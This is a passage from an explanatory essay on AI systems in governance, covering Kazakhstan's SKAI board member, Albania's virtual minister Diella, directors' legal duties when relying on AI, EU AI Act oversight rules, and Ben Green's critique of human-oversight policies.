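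In the autumn of 2026 the board met to review the year's first nine months, a year after SKAI debuted at a meeting with the same agenda. Kazpravda's *Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026) covers the results, the investment projects and the prime minister's criticism of missed deadlines, but doesn't mention SKAI. This omission doesn't prove the fund has stopped using it.

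On 11 November anti-corruption officers detained the fund's chief executive on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. No court has found him guilty, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*, and nothing published about the case connects it with SKAI. Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that a new chief executive took over on 1 December and that the president gave the government a month to propose reforms.

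The dispute over the seat would have mattered in practice if the board had ever split. Suppose three people had voted for an investment and three against, and SKAI had cast the deciding vote in favor. If the investment failed, the three people who voted for it could be held to account, but they were not a majority, and nobody would be responsible for SKAI's vote. If SKAI was never lawfully a director, an opponent could also argue that the board had never approved the investment.

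### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. AKSHI, the state agency for digital services, developed it with Microsoft. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet, responsible for public procurement. He promised that it would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them completely free of corruption.

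The promise addressed bribery and favouritism in public contracts, a long-standing problem in Albania, which wants to join the European Union. An AI system can't take a bribe or favour a relative. But people write the specifications for a tender, choose the data and the scoring rules, and maintain the software. Someone who wanted a particular company to win could specify equipment that only this company sells, and the system would then award it the contract.

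Diella addressed parliament by video that month, saying it was there to help people, not replace them. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Legally, though, the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating the virtual minister and for how it works, rather than making Diella a minister as it did the human ministers. He therefore answers for whatever Diella does.

Diella's documented work is mostly that of the original assistant, which helps people find services and obtain documents. This is useful but very different from choosing who wins a public contract. In November 2026 the government stated that decisions remain with people. That position is easier to defend than the original promise, but it means Diella has the title of minister without the power to make decisions.

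Albanian prosecutors have investigated officials at AKSHI over suspected manipulation of tenders. The suspicions concern the officials, not Diella, and an investigation does not establish guilt. But the case shows that a procurement system would be vulnerable to misconduct at the agency that runs it. Citizens who can't inspect the software have to trust that agency, and they would need an outside body to check both the agency and the software.

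### Formal power and actual influence

SKAI and Diella have impressive titles, but nobody has shown that either has changed an important decision. An AI system can also influence decisions without formal authority. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm, Deep Knowledge Ventures, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL could not legally be a director, so it was at most an observer without a vote. But according to the firm, the human members agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL's analysis supported it, which in effect gave it a veto.

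Samruk-Kazyna may be moving the same way outside its boardroom. It has more than 35 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in areas such as procurement, finance, hiring and investment. The fund's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes plans to extend them to its companies and sets a target of up to 70% of decisions "taken with AI support" within two years. "AI support" could mean anything from checking the spelling in a memo to ranking the bidders for a pipeline.

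If the agents do rank bidders, they could influence the fund far more than SKAI's vote does. Suppose staff use an AI system to reduce 20 proposed projects to three, and the board then picks one. The system has already removed 17 projects before the board chooses. The directors can't object to the loss of a good project if they never hear about it. Minutes that record only the final vote would show a decision made entirely by people.

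A shareholder or citizen who wants to know how much power an AI system has should therefore ask what would have happened without it. An organisation can find out from members' first judgements, if it recorded these before showing members the analysis, and from a random sample of the projects that the system rejected. Neither SKAI's voting record nor Diella's title provides this evidence.

### What company law expects of directors

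Many directors already use AI systems privately to summarise board papers, compare them with earlier ones or think of questions, often without a company policy on it. Company law generally allows this. Directors may take advice from many sources, but they must use their own judgement and remain responsible for the result. British law explicitly gives every director a duty to exercise independent judgement.

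A shared summary can weaken a board even if each director uses it sensibly. Suppose a 400-page set of papers contains a warning on page 312. If five directors read the papers separately, only one of them has to notice it, but if they all save time by reading the same AI summary instead, and it leaves the warning out, they will all miss it.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, which requires every director to be a natural person. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on information from any other person if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence, and the person was selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

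An AI system is not a legal person, so a director who simply asks a chatbot whether to approve a merger probably can't claim to have relied on an expert. The director is in a better position if a finance officer has used the system, checked its work and taken responsibility for the analysis. The director's protection then depends on the officer. This gives companies a reason to put a competent person between the AI system and the board, but it also tempts them to use someone who only passes the analysis on.

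Delaware's courts have set limits to this protection. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without seeing any documents about the price. The court found them grossly negligent. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), which concerned a huge severance payment at Disney, the court listed ways in which shareholders can defeat a board's claim that it relied on an expert. They can show, for example, that:

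- the directors did not in fact rely on the expert;
- they did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence;
- they were at fault for a careless choice of expert;
- they missed an issue so obvious that it was grossly negligent not to consider it, whatever the expert advised.

If the hospital were a Delaware company and a consultant presented the AI's forecast, a court would ask, under the second and third points, how anyone had tested the system on comparable purchases. The last point might cover the lack of radiographers, because a board that bought a scanner without asking who would operate it could hardly blame the consultant.

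Careless directors often face mild consequences. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Directors may therefore have a legal duty to check an AI's analysis and still pay no damages if they fail to.

Australian law requires more of a director who relies on advice. Section 189 of the Corporations Act presumes that her reliance was reasonable only if she acted in good faith and independently assessed the advice, taking into account her knowledge of the company and the company's complexity. Like Delaware's rule, the section covers advice from people, such as employees, professional advisers and fellow directors.

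In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the property group Centro had approved accounts that classified well over a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the auditors had also missed the error, but the court held that the directors should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice it, because they knew about the debts. The court didn't accept the volume of board papers as an excuse, since a board can control how much information it receives. An AI summary might help a board manage that volume, but it doesn't replace reading the documents that directors must personally approve.

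*ASIC v Bekier* (2026) concerned the regulator's claims against directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment over how they had handled information about money laundering and criminal links. To judge such claims, a court has to work out what was in the papers, what each person understood from them and what a careful person would have asked next. This is harder if a director read only an AI summary and nobody kept a copy of it. The company could make it easier by storing the summary with the original papers and recording who used it.

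### Artificial fiduciaries

In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the law professor Zhaoyi Li argues that the law should change to let AI systems serve as independent directors alongside human ones, with fiduciary duties adapted to AI.

The proposal responds to a familiar weakness of boards. Companies appoint independent directors to oversee the executives, but these directors work part-time, depend on the executives for information and may be friends with them. They may also avoid challenging executives for fear of losing invitations to join other boards. An AI system would not have this incentive, and it could read every document and compare this year's promises with last year's.

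As SKAI illustrates, an AI director's independence depends on who builds it, supplies its information and can switch it off. If the chief executive's staff do all three, the system is less independent than an outside director who can call the auditor or resign in protest. A law based on Li's idea would need to give these powers to someone else, perhaps a body that the shareholders choose.

A duty also needs a remedy when it is breached. A court can order a human director to pay compensation or ban her from running companies. It could ban an AI system too, but the system has no money to pay compensation, and a ban might not deter its supplier. Compulsory insurance would solve part of the problem, because investors could recover their losses and insurers would charge more for unreliable systems. But investors would still have no one to question about why the system voted as it did.

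A simpler alternative is for a board to have the AI system read everything, write its own analysis and send it to all directors and the auditor, without giving it a vote. This would provide most of the benefits of an AI director without a change in the law, but the system would have no power to make the board listen. Whether greater accuracy could justify that power is a moral question as well as a legal one.

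### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Company law mainly protects a company and its shareholders. The European Union's AI Act is more concerned with outsiders affected by a decision, such as job applicants and patients. Its oversight rules apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include some systems used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and emergency triage, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

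Article 14 is about how the supplier designs a high-risk system. People have to be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use, which means that the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
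- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, at least two competent people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The checks need to be separate because a second person who just trusts the first adds no protection.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work. The organisation must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital using a high-risk triage system could not comply by giving a junior nurse a login and 300 cases to approve in one morning.

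Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of an AI system in most of the listed high-risk areas. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation to explain clearly the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

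Suppose three members of a committee vote to refuse someone a place on a training course. One followed an AI system's score, one disliked the applicant's essay, and one thought the course was full. The committee can describe the AI's role accurately only if it recorded why each member voted as they did. An explanation written afterwards, perhaps by the same AI system, could satisfy the applicant even if it were false.

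These duties have not yet taken effect. They were to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act would also leave out many of the decisions discussed here. Its list of high-risk uses does not include a company's investments or the award of public contracts, so the oversight rules would probably not cover SKAI's vote or an AI system that chose the winners of tenders, even inside the EU. They also would not cover the hospital's choice between a scanner and a clinic, which affects thousands of patients but is not a decision about any individual patient.

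An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, deals more directly with how much influence a system has. It restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An organisation therefore can't always escape the rule by having a person approve the result.

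### Green's criticism of oversight duties

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to disagree with the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that these policies share two flaws.

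One criticism of human oversight policies is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Experiments on human review largely support this, since reviewers often follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones. Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but someone can know about the bias and still miss what a well-written analysis leaves out.

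The second flaw is that, if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives people a false sense of security and makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not use at all. The requirement also shifts blame from those who chose and built the system to the person overseeing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

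In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona while the car's safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also criticised Uber's poor safety culture and its failure to guard against such inattention, which is predictable when people watch a machine that rarely needs help. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

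If a committee followed a bad AI recommendation, the blame would probably fall on whoever signed the approval. If a hospital required the head nurse to approve all AI recommendations but gave her neither the data nor the time to check them, her signature would protect the managers who bought the system but do very little for patients.

Green argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that one is suitable for the decision at all and that the planned form of human oversight works in practice. The public should then be able to review this evidence, and the agency should not go ahead without democratic approval. Green does not conclude that organisations should let algorithms decide alone.

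Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the AI Act already makes suppliers responsible for designing systems that people can oversee, and makes the organisations that use those systems responsible for choosing competent overseers and giving them authority. If the head nurse lacked training, the hospital would be in breach, and she could point to the law when she asked for more time. The duty may therefore protect her from blame as well as expose her to it.

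Human reviewers can also help in ways that their average accuracy doesn't measure. A reviewer who is worse than the AI on ordinary cases may still be the only one who knows that the patient in front of her has been mistaken for someone else. A person with the power to reverse a decision gives those affected someone to persuade. Removing human review because it often fails would also remove these benefits.

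These replies are good reasons to keep a human role, but they don't show that oversight works in any particular organisation. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could appoint qualified reviewers, train them and document everything, and they could still miss most errors. Green's demand for evidence would fill this gap. Before relying on its reviewers for real patients, the hospital could give them 50 old cases, half with wrong recommendations, and count how many they reject in each half. If they rejected 12 of the 25 wrong recommendations and 11 of the 25 right ones, they would be doing little better than chance.
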